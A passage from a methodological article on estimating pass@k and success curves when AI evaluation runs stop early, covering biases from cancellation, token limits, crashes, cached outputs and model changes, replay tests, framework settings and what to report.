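You can't tell from an early-stopped log whether later attempts succeed less often because of harmful memory or because some problems are harder than others. Suppose there is no memory between attempts, two-ninths of the problems are always solved, and the rest have p = 0.1. The first attempt then solves 2/9 + 7/9 × 0.1 = 0.3 of the problems, and each later attempt solves a tenth of those remaining. The agent with p0 = 0.3 and p1 = 0.1 produces exactly the same pattern. In both cases, the share solved within five tries is 0.54. Clearing the conversation before each retry would raise it to 0.83 if memory is the cause, but wouldn't change it if the cause is difficulty.

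This weakens the evidence from real agents in Yang's paper. An agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on one try and 81.2% within three consecutive tries, while the formula for independent attempts at a single p predicts 98.6%. Yang sets p1 = 0.113 and matches the observed rate to within 0.001, but a close match is guaranteed when one unknown is chosen to fit one number. A mixture of 73% certain successes and 27% of problems with p = 0.113 would fit just as well. For two other agents that started afresh each time, the same formula overshoots by even more (0.867 predicted against 0.495 observed, and 0.790 against 0.441), and Yang attributes those gaps to differences in difficulty.

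Memory that helps later attempts is easier to detect. When attempts are independent, the expected success rate among the unsolved problems never rises from one attempt to the next, so a clear rise in the observed rate means something has changed between attempts.

Clearing the conversation between attempts may not be enough to make them independent. If an agent leaves half-finished files in a shared folder, the next agent can read them even if it starts with an empty prompt. Each attempt also needs a fresh copy of the environment.

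### Cancelling parallel attempts

Evaluators often launch several attempts at once and cancel the rest when one succeeds. Cancelling doesn't change whether the batch counts as solved, because it happens only after an attempt has succeeded. For a batch of eight attempts, the solved-or-not result is therefore an unbiased estimate of pass@8.

The pass@k curve below k = 8 can't be recovered, because attempts don't necessarily finish in the order the evaluator would have made them. With two parallel attempts and p = 0.5, the true pass@1 is 50%. But if right answers take one minute and wrong ones ten, the first attempt to finish is right whenever either attempt is, which is 75% of the time. If wrong answers are faster, the first to finish is right only when both are, which is 25% of the time.

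Counting the cancelled attempts as failures doesn't help, because each batch of two then has at most one success and the success rate averages 0.375. Dropping the cancelled attempts gives an average of 0.75 when correct attempts finish before wrong ones, because every solved batch then has one success and no failures.

Dropping cancelled attempts can bias the estimate because the cancelled attempts are the slow ones, and speed is related to correctness. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) found that, for all ten model configurations they studied on competition mathematics, the rate at which unfinished responses reached a correct answer rose early and then declined as the responses got longer. The attempts still running when another succeeds may therefore be less likely than average to end in a correct answer.

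Iyengar's formula describes a system that picks at random among its accepted answers. When attempts run in parallel and the system returns the first accepted answer, the formula applies only if arrival order is unrelated to correctness. If wrong answers that the grader accepts tend to arrive quickly, the system will return a wrong answer more often than the formula predicts.

Numbering parallel attempts before launch makes it possible to stop early and still estimate the whole pass@k curve. When an attempt succeeds, the evaluator cancels only those with higher numbers. If attempt 5 succeeds first, attempts 6 to 8 stop and attempts 1 to 4 continue. If attempt 2 then succeeds, attempts 3 and 4 stop and only attempt 1 continues. The lowest-numbered success is T, and the log is the same as if the attempts had run one at a time. This takes longer than cancelling everything at the first success,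 but it cancels only attempts that a sequential run would never have started.

### Limits that hard problems reach first

Most evaluations limit how long an attempt can run. A limit of, say, 4,096 output tokens doesn't break the method as long as it is the same for every attempt. With that limit, p is the chance of finishing correctly within 4,096 tokens, so an unfinished attempt counts as a failure.

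The choice of limit can matter a great deal. Jiang and colleagues recorded ten responses per question from each configuration and calculated what shorter limits would have given. Average pass@10 was 0.514 with 512 tokens and 0.958 with 4,096. They treat a correct finish and a wrong finish as competing events, with the limit cutting off whatever is still running. These are the outcomes at 4,096 tokens for four of the configurations, on 1,387 test questions:

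| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B have almost the same success rate, but more of Qwen3.5 9B's failures are unfinished responses. If a higher token limit allowed half of the unfinished responses to end correctly, Qwen3.5 9B would reach 93.1% and Qwen3 14B would reach 87.8%.

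Leaving out unfinished responses is a mistake because it overstates accuracy. Qwen3.5 9B is right in 97.7% of the responses it finishes, but in only 88.2% of all its responses under this limit. Replacing each unfinished attempt with a new one has the same effect. If 10% of attempts are right, 40% wrong and 50% unfinished, redrawing the unfinished ones doubles the success rate p from 0.1 to 0.2 and raises pass@5 from 0.41 to 0.67.

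A limit on total compute per problem causes a different error, because problems with long attempts get fewer of them. Suppose an attempt on the mixed benchmark uses one unit of compute for the easier half and three for the harder half. With a cap of ten attempts and a limit of 12 units per problem, the easier problems can get ten attempts and the harder ones only four.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
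| True pass@10 | 0.700 |
| Share solved within the limit | 0.592 |
| Kaplan-Meier estimate of pass@10 | 0.993 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is biased because only the easier problems get a fifth attempt, and it assumes that the harder ones would have succeeded just as often if they had continued. The share solved, 0.592, is still a valid measure of how much of the benchmark the model solves with 12 units per problem. The estimates of pass@1 to pass@4 are also valid, since every problem could have had four attempts. For larger k, the log has no data on the harder half of the problems.

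### Crashes and timeouts

If a server fails for reasons unrelated to the attempt, the evaluator can rerun that attempt. Dropping the whole problem inflates pass@k, because hard problems get more attempts and so have more chances to crash. Suppose each attempt on the mixed benchmark has a 5% chance of a crash that ends work on the problem, with a cap of ten attempts. About 33% of the harder problems crash, compared with 10% of the easier ones. The true pass@10 is 0.700, but dropping the crashed problems gives 0.772, and counting them as unsolved gives 0.608. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is correct here because the crash rate per attempt is the same for every problem.

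*Theoria* (2026), which tests a system for checking informal reasoning, reports a result with such losses. Login failures crashed the runs on nine of its 200 problems, and content filters blocked another six. The system certified answers to 105 of the remaining 185, or 56.8%. The rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 52.5%, if none of the 15 missing answers were certified, to 60%, if all were.

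Other crashes are part of the attempt. If the model writes a program that uses all the memory, rerunning the attempt until it doesn't crash inflates p. Which crashes count as the model's own depends on how much memory the evaluator provides. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least resources. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its limits on time, processors and memory by running tasks with plenty of headroom. Most of the errors left in version 4.0 are refusals by the model and responses that exceed the output limit, which should be scored as failures.

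Evaluation software can make these choices without the evaluator noticing. Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has an optional timeout for model calls. According to AISI's *inspect eval-retry* page, Inspect abandons and retries any call that exceeds it. If long responses trigger the timeout, this is the redrawing that doubled p in the example above. According to AISI's *Handling Errors* guide, Inspect doesn't score samples that fail with an error, and users can set how many such failures to tolerate. According to the *inspect eval-set* page, Inspect reruns unfinished samples after a crash by default, but it can also close them as terminated.

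Clock-time limits are risky too, because a busy server can use up the time allowed. UK AISI's *setting limits* page shows a working-time limit with clock time as a backstop, but warns that with some providers working time includes the client's retries. With those providers, a busy server could still lower p.

### Repeated outputs and changing models

Some software stores responses and returns the stored one when a request is repeated, so every attempt after the first is a copy. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem because it still generates a new response. With stored responses, at p = 0.2 and a cap of ten, the run would solve 20% of problems instead of 89% and use an average of 8.2 attempts per problem. Pass@1 would still be correct, but pass@k would equal pass@1 for every larger k.

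A fixed random seed can cause the same failure, which is why Jiang and colleagues used ten different seeds for each question. The text of the responses reveals the failure, but the success counts don't, because a benchmark where the model always solves 20% of the problems and never solves the other 80% would give the same counts. Two attempts may well arrive at the same number independently, but two identical pages of reasoning at a high temperature are almost certainly a copy. Deleting every repeated answer would be wrong, since a model that often gives the same wrong answer does have a low p.

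A provider can also change the model behind an unchanged name during a run. Suppose p rises from 0.2 to 0.4 on every problem halfway through a run with a cap of ten. The old model has a pass@10 of 0.893 and the new one 0.994. If the evaluator works in rounds and the change comes after round five, the estimated pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^5 × 0.6^5 = 0.975, which is wrong for both models, but the curve up to j = 5 is still correct for the old model. If the evaluator finishes each problem before starting the next, half the problems get each model. The estimated pass@10 is then 0.943 and pass@1 is 0.3, so even the first point on the curve mixes the two models.

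When sampling runs in rounds, an improved model may show up as a rising success rate among the remaining problems. A worse model is harder to detect, because that rate usually falls even when the model stays the same.

The environment can also change. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and names outside software that changes after release as one source. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, five of 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, which uses live websites, came from tasks that no longer worked because of problems such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls. If a site breaks during an early-stopped run, problems already solved still count as successes, while the rest use up their caps on attempts that can't succeed.

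Logs often lack the details needed to find such changes afterwards. Dong and colleagues used two language models as annotators and note that, for one of them, they recorded the model family (Claude Sonnet) but not the exact revision.

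## How to check and report an evaluation that stopped early

Anyone with one complete fixed-sample run can test an estimator for stopped logs by pretending that the run had stopped early.

### Replaying a finished run

A simulation can test the proposed estimator on a table with one row per problem and n grades in each row. Each run shuffles the grades within each row, applies the stopping rule from left to right, and computes the estimate from the shortened log. The test then compares the average estimate over a few thousand runs with the standard estimator's result on the full table. Meir and colleagues replayed their sampling policies on a saved table in much the same way.

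```
replay_test(table, rule, m, estimator, k, repeats):
    target = average over rows of standard(n, successes in row, k)
    results = empty list
    do this "repeats" times:
        logs = empty list
        for each row in table:
            shuffled = the row in random order
            add shuffled to logs, cut where the rule stops
                (at most m grades)
        add estimator(logs, k) to results
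    error = mean(results) - target
    noise = standard deviation(results) / sqrt(repeats)
    return error, noise
```

A correct estimator's error should be within about three times the noise. The chance that a shuffled row has a success in its first k places exactly equals the standard estimate for that row, so the solved-by-attempt score matches the target on average, however small the table is.

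This example has four problems with ten attempts at each, of which 8, 3, 1 and 0 succeed. The replay stops at the first success or after five attempts. The averages are exact and cover all possible orders of the attempts.

| Estimate from the stopped log | Full table | Average over replays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1, share solved on the first attempt | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| pass@1, average of S/N | 0.300 | 0.412 |
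| pass@1, all successes over all attempts | 0.300 | 0.198 |
| pass@3, share solved by attempt 3 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| pass@3, N and S in the standard estimator | 0.502 | 0.572 |
| pass@5, N and S in the standard estimator | 0.604 | 0.604 |

With 10,000 shuffles, the noise in the first row is 0.0017, so an error of 0.112 is too large to be noise. The test has to cover every k because no error appears in the last row.

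An estimator can also pass by luck if its errors on different rows cancel. Testing it separately on made-up rows with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n successes rules that out. If it matches on all n + 1 rows, it is unbiased at every p, because every possible result of n fixed attempts is one of those rows in some order. With n = 10 there are only 1,024 orders across all the rows, so a program can try every one instead of shuffling. The same test works for stopping at the second success or between batches.

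Shuffling removes the original order, so the replay can't detect memory between attempts or a model that changed during the run. Comparing the columns before shuffling can reveal these problems. With independent attempts and a constant p, every column has the same expected success rate. If the first column averages 40% and the tenth 30% over 500 problems, something probably changed. This check would miss stored responses, since all the columns would be identical.

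The UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* post suggests trying its optstop tool on a finished evaluation first, then running it in "shadow mode", where every planned attempt still takes place, and only then letting it stop attempts. This is sensible, but one finished run provides only one order of attempts, so a small gap between the stopped and full scores could be due to chance. *Knowing When to Stop* also reordered its trials and reports that the intervals had full coverage in 90 of 90 comparisons, because they were wide enough to absorb the shifts that stopping caused, which averaged up to 0.015. Comparing averages over many replays is a stricter test, because it would reveal a consistent shift of that size.

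### What evaluation software does

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, refers to repeated attempts at a problem as "epochs". According to its *Early Stopping* guide, users can write a class that Inspect calls before each attempt to decide whether to skip it, so stopping at the first success takes a little custom code. The log lists every skipped attempt with its epoch number, so N is the planned number of epochs minus the number skipped.

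Inspect then combines each problem's grades using a function called a reducer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* guide lists the average as the default and the standard estimator as an option. Neither guide specifies what a reducer receives for skipped epochs. If it receives only the existing grades, both the default, which gives S/N, and the pass@k option, which uses N and S, are biased. The "max" reducer still estimates pass@m correctly, because it returns 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

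Even a run without early stopping can have different values of n across problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference explains that reducers skip attempts that a scorer could not grade. Skipping them is harmless only if grading failures are unrelated to correctness.

A setting called "attempts" can also make pass@1 misleading. In a capture-the-flag example (a hacking exercise where the agent must find hidden text), the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide sets it to 3, which lets the agent retry after a wrong submission. All three submissions belong to one epoch, so the apparent pass@1 is the chance of success within three sequential tries.

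EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used framework, runs a preset number of repeats, and its *Scoring & Metrics* guide describes no option to stop on success. By default, the harness scores only the first repeat. This gives the correct pass@1 estimate for a run that stopped early, but in a fixed-sample run it ignores the other repeats even though they contain useful data. Users can choose the average or the standard estimator instead.

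NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator and Microsoft's *Scoring Functions* library also have functions for the standard estimator. Microsoft defines n as the "total number of trials run". When sampling stops at the first correct answer, that total is N, so a user who follows the definition gets a biased result. A function that receives only n, c and k can't check whether n was fixed in advance.

### Intervals for the solved-by-attempt curve

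Evaluators usually compute an interval around the curve by resampling problems. For a benchmark of 100 problems, each repetition draws 100 with replacement, keeps each problem's N and S together, and recomputes the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each j form the interval. NVIDIA's tool uses 10,000 repetitions. Resampling individual attempts would be wrong because a second attempt exists only if the first one failed.

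If the model solved 70 of 100 problems by the cap, the interval runs from about 61% to 79%. It reflects chance in the choice of problems as well as in the attempts. Rerunning the same problems would give less variation, and up to half the cap, the curve itself provides an estimate of how much. The variance of one problem's score at attempt j is

q^j × (1 − q^j) = q^j − q^(2j) = pass@2j − pass@j.

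The variance of the benchmark score at j is therefore pass@2j minus pass@j, divided by the number of problems. On the mixed benchmark from earlier sections, pass@5 is 0.597 and pass@10 is 0.700. With 100 problems, the standard deviation of the pass@5 estimate is the square root of 0.103/100, or 3.2 points, the same as in the earlier comparison of designs. When j is more than half the cap, the log does not extend to 2j samples, and the interval from resampling problems is a cautious substitute.

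If the model solves all 30 of 30 problems, every resample gives 100%, so the resampling interval has no width. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which Inspect offers for correct/incorrect scores, runs from 88.6% to 100%.

### What readers can recover from published results

*Pdb or Not to Be* ran each of its coding agents three times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and stated its pass@k estimator. One agent, which used ordinary shell commands and the model Nemotron-3-Ultra, had a pass@1 of 56.7%, pass@2 of 62.7% and pass@3 of 65.4%.

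These three numbers determine the share of tasks that the agent solved zero, one, two or three times. It never solved 34.6% of them. A task solved once counts 2/3 towards pass@2 and 1 towards pass@3, so the 2.7-point gap between pass@2 and pass@3 means that 8.1% were solved exactly once. The pass@1 figure then implies that 9.9% were solved twice and 47.4% all three times, which matches the published pass^3. Stopping at the first success would have taken an average of 1 + (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) = 1 + 0.433 + 0.373 = 1.81 runs per task instead of 3.

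Readers can learn much less from a single headline number. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports the share of capture-the-flag tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts, which was 55% for the newest models. A model with that score could have an average success rate anywhere from 5.5%, if it solved each of the solved tasks only once, to 55%, if it solved them every time.

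Papers don't always use "pass@k" for independent attempts. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) uses it for the share of problems solved by round k as a model revises a single proof. The first submission is round 0, so pass@1 allows two submissions. The paper explains this in an appendix, but someone who sees only the label would probably misread it. *MathlibLemma* (2026) uses separate names, Success@K for sequential repair and Pass@16 for 16 independent attempts, and warns against comparing the two directly.

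Fixed-sample runs need little explanation. For example, *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark of small gaps in mathematical proofs, states that every target received eight candidate proofs and gives the formula.

Costs need to be reported as carefully as scores, because they also depend on which attempts are counted. *Eureka* (2026) reports that a theorem-proving service proved 83.4% of 2,012 entries on the first attempt and 94.2% after restarts. The first figure is a pass@1, but the second isn't a pass@k because restarts continued from saved work. The total cost, counting each proved entry only up to its first accepted proof, was $307.24. Of this, 15% went on failed attempts at entries that were later proved and 27% on the 116 entries that were never proved. Counting only the successful runs would give about $0.09 per proved entry, compared with $0.16 when failures are included.

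*h1* (2026), another theorem-proving paper, reports costs with and without unsuccessful groups of attempts. No attempt succeeded on one problem, Erdős 125, so the average cost of a success is undefined, though the average cost of trying can still be calculated.

### The minimum to report

A report on an early-stopped run should include:

- the cap, and whether it was the same for every problem
- the stopping rule, including any limit on the total budget
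- the number of attempts made on each problem and which attempt first succeeded, if any
- whether attempts ran one at a time or in parallel, and whether each started afresh
- the estimator for each published score
- an interval from resampling problems.

If space is short, most of the results fit in a single row of counts. Here is one for 100 problems with a cap of ten:

| First solved on attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Never |
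| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems | 28 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 30 |

A reader can calculate from this row that pass@1 is 28%, pass@5 is 60% and pass@10 is 70%, and that the run took 498 attempts. The reader can also compute the intervals from the counts.

### Comparing two models

Suppose one developer reports that a model solved 60% of a benchmark and another reports 70% for a different model. If the caps were five and ten attempts per problem respectively, both figures could come from the row of counts above, so they are no evidence that the second model is better. The models can be compared by cutting the longer log at five attempts per problem and counting any problem first solved later as unsolved. This gives exactly the log that a cap of five would have produced. Extending the shorter log to a cap of ten would require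 new attempts, but only at its unsolved problems.

The result also depends on the estimator. The same row gives a pass@1 of 28% from first attempts, 41.6% from averaging S/N and 14.1% from dividing all successes by all attempts. Comparing two models with the same biased formula can still be unfair, as the earlier example of models A and B showed. Using a different estimator for each model is acceptable if both are unbiased for the same pass@k, though one model's score may be much noisier.

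Using the same k doesn't make two results comparable if the procedures differ. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics proofs, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 11.70% of problems under its pass@32 protocol and 44.00% as an agent that could use feedback from the proof checker. It presents these as separate settings and reports the token use for each, which shows that the agent also used far more tokens.

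When both models attempt the same problems, the evaluator should resample the problems and use both models' results for each one drawn. Suppose that with a cap of five attempts, one model solves 60 of 100 problems and the other solves the same 60 plus six more. The standard deviation of the difference is 2.4 points with this paired resampling, but 6.8 points if the evaluator treats the two scores as independent. The UK AI Security Institute suggests using intervals to see whether two models' accuracies overlap. In this example the separate intervals overlap heavily, even though the six-point difference is about two and a half paired standard deviations. Readers can do the paired calculation only if both developers publish results for each problem.
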